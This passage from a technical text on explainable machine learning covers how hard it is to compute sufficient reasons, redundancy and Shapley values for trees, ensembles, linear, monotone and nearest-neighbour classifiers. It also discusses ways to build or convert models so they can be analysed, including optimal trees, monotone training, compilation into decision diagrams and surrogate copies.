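*Additive Models Explained* gives the same results for boosted trees as for networks. Unless P = NP, this cannot be right for trees that only compare a feature with thresholds, because such trees add up to a step function that changes only at those thresholds. We can evaluate each step once and find the extremes quickly. Additive models built from such trees are therefore easy cases for the first three questions.

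Only redundancy is easier to check with continuous features. In the earlier classifier that approves if 4x1 + 4x2 + x3 ≥ 4, x3 is redundant with yes/no features because the other two contribute either 0 points or at least 4, so the one point from x3 never changes the outcome. If x1 can take any value between 0 and 1, an applicant with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0 has 3.2 points, and the outcome depends on x3. Totals from continuous curves cannot skip the range where a feature matters, so if the classifier uses both classes, a feature is redundant only if its curve is flat. (The paper's condition is that the curve is zero, which is equivalent once the curves are centred.) In a classifier that approves everyone, every feature is redundant. If the features are whole numbers from a large range, the totals can again skip the range where a feature matters, and redundancy becomes coNP-complete even for splines.

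### Ensembles

According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, the queries stay hard for an ensemble even if every member has a small fixed size, as long as the number of members can grow. In the random forest from the satisfiability proof, for example, each tree checks one short condition, and the difficulty comes from combining the trees.

Using fewer members makes an ensemble easier to analyse if the members are trees. Inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree receive the same votes and therefore the same class. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most m^k combinations of leaves, since some paths may conflict, and we can treat each possible combination like a leaf of one large tree. Two trees with 400 leaves each have up to 160,000 combinations, while a hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to about 10^90, although both ensembles contain 800 leaves. The paper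 therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. It does not compare their accuracy, and the larger ensemble may well be more accurate.

For a fixed number of trees, checking a sufficient reason, finding the nearest change, counting, and computing Shapley values take polynomial time, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree. For the polynomial-time queries, the exponent in the running time probably has to depend on the number of trees, unless the number of leaves per tree is also limited.

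In an ensemble of linear models, two members are enough to make checking a reason coNP-complete and finding a nearest change NP-complete. As with linear filters for realistic inputs, this is because two linear tests together can force a total to hit an exact target. With five members, finding the smallest reason is already Σ2P-complete. Combining neural networks adds no difficulty of this kind, because an ensemble of networks can be rewritten as one larger network in polynomial time.

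### Naive Bayes, monotone and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Naive Bayes with two classes and yes/no features becomes a linear classifier when we take logarithms, so the results for linear classifiers apply to it. Barceló and colleagues cite work by Marques-Silva and others on listing the minimal sufficient reasons for both naive Bayes and linear classifiers. The logarithms are usually irrational, so a program has to round them. Coarse rounding makes counting feasible, but it can change the predicted class of inputs close to the threshold.

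If we know that a classifier is monotone in every feature, one minimal sufficient reason is easy to find, even for a neural network. To check whether a set of features is sufficient for an approval, we set all the others to their lowest values and run the classifier once. If it still approves, no other values can lead to a rejection. The deletion procedure then takes one run per feature instead of one proof per feature.

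Monotonicity does not make the other queries easy. Suppose a classifier approves applicants who have at least one feature from each pair on a list, where pairs may share features. For an applicant with every feature, the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest set that includes a feature from each pair. Finding this set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Redundancy remains coNP-complete, because the point systems in the subset-sum proof have only positive weights and are therefore monotone.

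For a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest case (k = 1), we can check whether a reason is sufficient by trying each stored case of the other class. With yes/no features, we keep the values in the reason, copy the rest from the stored case and run the classifier. Copying brings the input as close as possible to that case relative to all the others, so if the class never changes, the reason is sufficient. Finding the fewest changes that alter the class is harder, because the changes must bring the input closer to a case of the other class than to every case of its own, and vertex cover can be encoded as this problem.

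With numeric features and Euclidean distance, even the nearest change is easy to find for k = 1. The inputs that lie closer to a given case of the other class than to any case of the original class form a region with flat walls. Finding the point in this region closest to the input is a standard optimisation problem, solvable in polynomial time. We repeat this for each case of the other class and keep the shortest distance. For larger k, we must also consider which cases make up the majority, and the number of possible groups grows quickly.

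### Exact Shapley values

The table shows how hard it is to compute exact Shapley values when features are independent, as reported in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* and *Additive Models Explained*.

| Classifier and output | Cost |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, class | P |
| Ensemble of k trees, class | Polynomial for fixed k, #P-hard in general |
| Linear model, score | P |
| Linear model, class | #P-complete, but feasible with small whole-number weights |
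| ReLU network, class | #P-hard |

For a tree, we can calculate Shapley values one approving path at a time, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. Our example is the lender's tree and the applicant who has all four features, with all 16 applicants equally likely. The path "income, history" gives 72/192 each to income and history. The path "income, no history, collateral, guarantor" gives 11/192 each to income, collateral and the guarantor, and −45/192 to history, because having a credit history takes the applicant off this path. Adding these up gives the values we found earlier by going through all the sets of features, such as 83/192 for income.

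For the score of a linear model, the earlier formula needs only the weights and the features' averages. In the lender's point system, it gives values of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The class is harder to analyse because of the threshold. Whether two points for history change the class depends on the applicant's other points, so we have to know how many combinations reach each total. We also cannot use the score's values for the class, because income is worth 1.5 times as much as history for the score but about three times as much for the class.

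### From a family to a particular classifier

An algorithm that works for every free decision diagram also works for decision trees, because a tree is a diagram whose branches never rejoin. A hardness result for diagrams does not automatically carry over to trees, since the hard cases may depend on branches that rejoin. For example, Bassan and colleagues describe redundancy as harder to check for one input than globally in decision trees, but the coNP-completeness result concerns free decision diagrams. In a tree, we can list all the minimal contrastive reasons for an input in polynomial time by comparing the input with the leaves of the other class, and a feature in none of these reasons is redundant for that input. This comparison is not always feasible in a diagram, which can have exponentially many paths, as the small diagram for parity does.

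Hard families also contain easy classifiers. The lender's rule stays simple when we write it as a rule list or a small neural network, and the hard rule lists in the proofs may differ greatly from those a bank would use. Audemard and colleagues call for experiments to measure how hard their queries are in practice. An analyst can check the number of trees or rules, the size of the weights, and whether the developers built the model to be monotone. If nothing makes the query easier, it is still worth running a solver with a time limit.

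A family that a computer can analyse quickly may be hard for people to read. For example, the tree for the classifier with ten pairs of features supports all nine of Audemard's queries but has more than a thousand leaves. The rule list belongs to a family that supports none of these queries, but it fits in one sentence: reject anyone with two "no" answers in the same pair, and approve everyone else.

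## Building or converting a classifier so that it can be analysed

A developer who knows which questions people will ask about a classifier can choose a form that makes those questions easy to answer. The simplest option is to train a restricted model, such as a small decision tree. If that isn't accurate enough, the developer can constrain a larger model during training, allow a few interactions between features, convert a finished classifier into a form that is easier to analyse, or replace it with a simpler copy.

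### Small optimized trees

In a tree with at most four levels of tests, every prediction has a sufficient reason of at most four features. CART, the standard program for building trees, greedily picks the test that best separates the classes, then does the same within each branch. Like the search for regional curves, this can miss features that only help in combination. If the true rule is x1 XOR x2 and CART starts with a third feature that is weakly related to the class, a tree limited to two levels has only one level left, which is too few to express the rule.

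An optimizing program searches for the decision tree of a given size that is most accurate on the training data. For each possible first test, it solves the two branches as separate, smaller problems. It stores the solutions because the same subproblems recur. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, but these programs can now handle hundreds of thousands of cases.

Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 datasets. With limits of three, four and five levels, the optimized trees were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new data. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than optimized trees with five levels, but its trees were five times as large. This difference in size did not shrink with more data. Van der Linden and colleagues also found that developers still need to tune the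 size of an optimized tree, because a tree that grows to the maximum allowed size can overfit.

### Trees that branch on curves

An ordinary tree needs at least two tests to separate normal body temperatures from those that are too low or too high. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let a single test send several separate intervals of a feature to the same branch. At each node, their program does the following:

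1. For each feature, it fits a small tree to that feature alone, which cuts its range into intervals.
2. It assigns the intervals to branches, changing one assignment at a time to separate the classes as well as possible.
3. It uses the feature with the best result.

These trees averaged 86.3% accuracy on 26 datasets, compared with 85.2% for CART. A version with up to three branches per node reached 87.8%. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that such tests can be harder to read than thresholds, and they did not evaluate the trees with users.

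We can still analyse such a tree by comparing its leaves, although a path may limit a feature to several intervals instead of one. This method fails for trees in which a test can depend on two features at once. For example, if each feature is the colour of one country on a map, a single path could require neighbouring countries to have different colours. Checking whether any input reaches the leaf at the end of that path would mean solving a map-colouring problem, which is NP-complete for three colours.

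### Rules with short reasons for both classes

A rule set with short rules gives short reasons for approvals, but the reasons for rejections can be long, because a rejected applicant has to fail every rule. The nested k-DNFs of Cooper and colleagues avoid this by taking all rules from a grid with k rows and k columns. A rule may take any number of entries from the left end of each row, up to k entries in total. The lender's rule fits into such a grid with k = 3, although it needs only two rows:

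| Row | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | History |
| 2 | Collateral | Guarantor |

The rule "income and history" takes both entries from row 1. The rule "income, collateral and guarantor" takes one entry from row 1 and two from row 2.

To explain a rejection, we need a set of missing features that breaks every rule. A rule that contains an entry also contains every entry to its left in the same row. If no entry occurs twice, the leftmost missing feature in a row therefore breaks every rule that the row's other missing features break. One feature per row is enough, so the reason has at most k features. Cooper and colleagues prove the same limit for grids with repeated entries.

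The grid contains at most k² features, and all others are redundant. With k = 4 that leaves at most 65,536 combinations of yes/no values, so a computer can answer any question about the classifier by listing them.

The learning program fills the grid row by row with entries that are common in one class and rare in the other. It then tries rules from longest to shortest and keeps those that cover more correct than incorrect cases among those not yet covered. The rules were less accurate than CART trees with k levels on seven of the 11 datasets with k = 4 and on nine with k = 6, although Cooper and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable. The largest gap was on tic-tac-toe positions, where the trees reached 92% and the rules 78%. Learning rules for the opposite class helped on some datasets. The rule sets were much smaller than the trees. For the COMPAS data at k = 6, there were about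 six rules, while the tree had 51 leaves, but the rules describe only one class and the leaves describe both.

### Additive and locally additive models

Additive models suit features with gradual effects, which trees can only approximate in steps. If an additive model has no interactions and the extremes of its curves are easy to find, the greedy method finds a smallest sufficient reason. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes locally additive models, which give a feature several curves, each for a different region of the other features. Training starts by fitting a boosted tree ensemble and finding regions where each feature's effect has a consistent shape. It then keeps the regions that most improve an additive copy of the ensemble and fits the final curves to the original data.

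These models added about eight curves to a plain additive model. On the classification datasets where boosted trees beat the plain model, these models closed a median of 31% of the gap, and 41% when the regions could depend on three conditions instead of two.

The curves no longer show the full effect of changing a feature. In the bicycle rental model, temperature has one curve for the night and another for the day. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also makes the contribution of temperature jump, and the curve for the hour does not include this jump. The plots mark such jumps and their direction. If all of a feature's curves rise and all its jumps go upwards, the model is monotone in that feature.

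### Monotone training

Developers can train a classifier so that a feature never affects the score in the wrong direction. For example, to keep the score from falling as income rises, a boosting program rejects any split that gives lower incomes a higher output than higher incomes. Later splits could still reverse this order, so the program also limits the outputs of later leaves. If the two sides of a split have outputs of 0.2 and 0.6, every later leaf on the low side must stay at or below the midpoint of 0.4, and every later leaf on the high side must stay at or above it. Each tree is then monotone, and so is their sum. The method also excludes some monotone trees whose leaves cross the midpoint.

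One way to ensure that raising a feature never lowers a ReLU network's score is to allow only non-negative weights on every connection between the feature and the score. Raising the feature then never lowers the output of any unit it affects. During training, the program can store a number v for each of these connections and use v² as the weight.

If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, this restriction rules out more than falling scores. The score is then a convex function, so if the network rejects two applicants, it must also reject anyone exactly halfway between them. It cannot express "approve if income and savings are both at least 4", because that rule rejects applicants with values of (10, 0) and (0, 10) but approves one with (5, 5). Adding units that output their input or zero, whichever is smaller, solves this. The score

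min(0, income − 4) + min(0, savings − 4)

is zero if the applicant meets both conditions and negative otherwise, and it never falls as either feature rises.

A monotone model cannot represent an effect that changes direction, such as that of body temperature. The fast method for finding a minimal sufficient reason requires a model that is monotone in every feature.

Monotone constraints can reduce accuracy considerably. Of the 33 models Kumar trained on the earthquake data, the unconstrained ones were 74% to 84% accurate and the monotone ones 67% to 71%. Always predicting "no sliding" would be 58% accurate, and constraining the main boosted ensemble removed more than half of its advantage over this baseline. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the strength of shaking may partly have identified a site's location, and a monotone model is less able to use that information. The loss of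 accuracy should be smaller where the true relationship is monotone and the data cover it well.

### Allowing a few interactions

Additive models with interactions have terms that depend on several features. Their order is the largest number of features in any term. The lender's rule is a model of order three, because the lender approves exactly when

−1/2 + x1x2 + x1x3x4 ≥ 0.

Any set of approval rules with at most k features each becomes a model of order k in the same way, with one term per rule. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* uses this to prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2P-hard for additive networks, as it is for ordinary networks, at some fixed order that the theorem does not specify. Even checking a single reason is hard once the model has terms for pairs of features. If each of these terms subtracts a point when its two features differ, finding the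 lowest score means splitting the features into two groups so that as many of those pairs as possible are separated. This is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

The paper gives two ways to make the search easier. One is to require a stricter form of sufficiency, in which a feature that is free to vary can take different values in different terms. Suppose an applicant has income and a guarantor. One term adds two points for income if the applicant also has a credit history, and another adds two points for a guarantor if the applicant has none. The applicant gets two points either way, so income and the guarantor are sufficient if the threshold is one point. They are not sufficient under the stricter condition, because credit history can be absent in the first term and present in the second, which leaves no points.

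This condition lets the program analyse each term separately. The program calculates how far each term can fall for each set of freed features. A reason qualifies if these falls add up to no more than the applicant's margin above the threshold, and an optimization program finds the smallest qualifying set. For neural terms, a verifier supplies upper and lower bounds on the falls and tightens them until both lead to a set of the same size. The number of rounds grows linearly with the size of the model, but each call to the verifier or the optimizer can take exponential time.

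The other way keeps ordinary sufficiency but requires sparse interactions. The program merges terms that share a feature into groups. Each feature then belongs to only one group, so it can't be given conflicting values, and the result is a true smallest sufficient reason. The groups must be small because the program considers every subset of each group. A group of six features has 64 subsets, and one of 20 has over a million.

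On nine tabular datasets, the new method found shorter reasons on average for sparse models with pair terms than two deletion methods did. For one credit dataset with 20 features, it needed about 6 features, compared with 11 and 13 for the deletion methods. It was the fastest method on seven of the nine datasets, although the paper names only one on which it was slower. The table compares three kinds of additive network. The times are averages per explanation, and the model with all pairs uses the stricter condition.

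| Dataset | No interactions | All pairs | Sparse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 86.2%, 6 s | 88.9%, 72 s | 87.8%, 50 s |
| COMPAS | 66.5%, 4 s | 67.4%, 26 s | 68.0%, 40 s |
| Heart disease | 85.2%, 1 s | 85.2%, 131 s | 85.2%, 183 s |

On these datasets, the models with interactions gained at most 2.7 percentage points in accuracy, although the abstract describes them as much more accurate. On bicycle rentals, raising the order from two to four increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the program then found a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of inputs. All these reasons cover only small changes to the input. When the numeric features in the heart disease data could vary over their full range, the average reason under the stricter condition grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

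### Compiling a classifier into a diagram

Compilation changes how a classifier is written without changing any of its predictions, so it costs no accuracy. One target is an ordered decision diagram, which tests the features in a fixed order and lets branches rejoin when the same decisions remain. To compile the lender's point system, we read the features in order and keep track of the points:

1. Without income, at most four points are possible, so reject. With income, continue with three points.
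2. With a credit history, the total reaches five, so approve. Otherwise, continue with three points.
3. Without collateral, at most four points are possible, so reject. Otherwise, continue with four points.
4. With a guarantor, approve. Otherwise, reject.

This is the lender's tree again. To count the approved applicants, we start at the last test and work backwards.

| Test | Approved if "no" | Approved if "yes" | Total |
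|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Collateral | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| History | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Income | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The 4 in the history row stands for the four combinations of collateral and guarantor, so the total is 4 + 1 = 5. Each node needs only one calculation, even if many paths lead to it. For the earlier classifier that requires a "yes" in each of ten pairs, a diagram that tests the two features of each pair one after the other needs only 20 nodes, while a tree needs more than a thousand leaves.

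The size of the diagram depends on the order of the features. If the diagram tests one feature from every pair before testing any of their partners, it has to distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities for which pairs still need a "yes", and this number doubles with each extra pair. For some functions, every order leads to an exponentially large diagram. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can be smaller because, as *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, it branches on groups of features and treats some combinations of their values alike. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large ordered diagrams. The arrangement of the features matters for SDDs too, and according to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), it can make the difference between linear and exponential size.

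*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compiles networks whose units output only yes or no. It turns each unit into a small circuit, connects the circuits as in the network, and converts the result into an SDD one gate at a time. The last stage is difficult because, as *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) points out, the computation needed to combine two SDDs is proportional to the product of their sizes, so the diagrams can grow quickly as the program adds gates.

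Black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels are an example of how fast this growth can be. If a unit adds up the 256 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, an ordered diagram has to record one running total. A diagram for several units may have to record a total for each.

| Units | Maximum number of nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,896 |
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 1.1 billion |

Real diagrams can be much smaller, because different totals often lead to the same decisions. But no method can compile every network into a small diagram in polynomial time unless counting the inputs a network approves also takes only polynomial time, which would contradict standard assumptions. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) writes the network as a logical formula, then compiles the formula into an SDD to compute Shapley values. In the worst case, the time is exponential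 in the formula's treewidth, which measures how densely its parts are connected. Compilation is therefore most promising for small networks with yes/no features that people will query many times, since each network needs to be compiled only once.

### Replacing a classifier with a simpler copy

If compilation fails, we can train a simple model to imitate the classifier. We label many inputs with the classifier's outputs and fit a tree or an additive model to this data. We then report how often the two models predict different classes on fresh inputs.

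A copy can agree with the original on most inputs and still lead to wrong conclusions about it. For example, the copy "approve if the applicant has income and a credit history" agrees with the lender on 15 of the 16 applicants, or 94%. But collateral and the guarantor are redundant in the copy and not in the original, and the copy rejects one of the five applicants the lender approves. An analyst should therefore measure disagreement separately for each class and for important groups, and look for a pattern among the inputs on which the models differ. As with monotonicity, testing random inputs can only show that exceptions are rare, and proving that the two models never disagree requires a verifier.

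Agreement between scores needs particular care. The program for locally additive models uses the measure

R² = 1 − (average squared difference from the original's score) / (variance of the original's score).

R² can be close to 1 even if the classes often differ, because small errors can change the class when many scores lie near the threshold. The program also calculates R² on the training data and uses it only to choose regions.

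These problems disappear if the copy replaces the original. Explanations of the copy are then exact for the decisions people receive, and the developer has to compare how accurately the two models predict real outcomes instead of how often they agree. If the original stays in use, a proof about the copy does not apply to the original.

### Whether analysable models are less accurate

On tabular data, whether a model simple enough to analyse is less accurate depends on the model and the task. In the experiments with locally additive models, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, outperformed a plain additive model on only five of the ten classification datasets, but on 12 of the 14 datasets with numeric outcomes.

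Single trees tend to lose more. In *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025), a language model built trees for 17 datasets with at most 2,500 rows each. It used programs to propose splits, test them and prune branches, and each tree cost at most $0.30. These trees beat tuned CART on 16 of the 17 datasets. The table compares the best single tree from any method in the study with the best of three stronger models: XGBoost, the neural network ensemble TabM and the pretrained network TabPFN v2. For the first four datasets, it shows the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so higher is better. For the last two, it shows the typical error, so lower is better.

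| Dataset | Best single tree | Best stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Credit | 0.717 | 0.792 |
| Hazelnut | 0.904 | 0.988 |
| Blood | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| Airfoil | 2.96 | 1.05 |
| Insurance | 4,410 | 4,580 |

The stronger models performed better than single trees on most datasets, and on airfoil noise the tree's error was almost three times as large. But single trees did best on the blood and insurance data, and the difference on the fitness data was tiny. A developer can't tell in advance how a simple model will compare, so it makes sense to train a strong model as a benchmark even when planning to use the simple one.

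The language model can also take instructions, for example to make a tree monotone or to rely less on a protected feature. Yakushev and colleagues note that the record of its reasoning is not a formal guarantee. However, because the result is a tree, a developer can check monotonicity by comparing its leaves.

None of these comparisons covers images or text. For such data, a small tree or an additive model needs readable features, which usually have to come from a neural network. The simple model is then only the last step of the classifier, and its accuracy and any proof about it depend on how well the network recognises those features.
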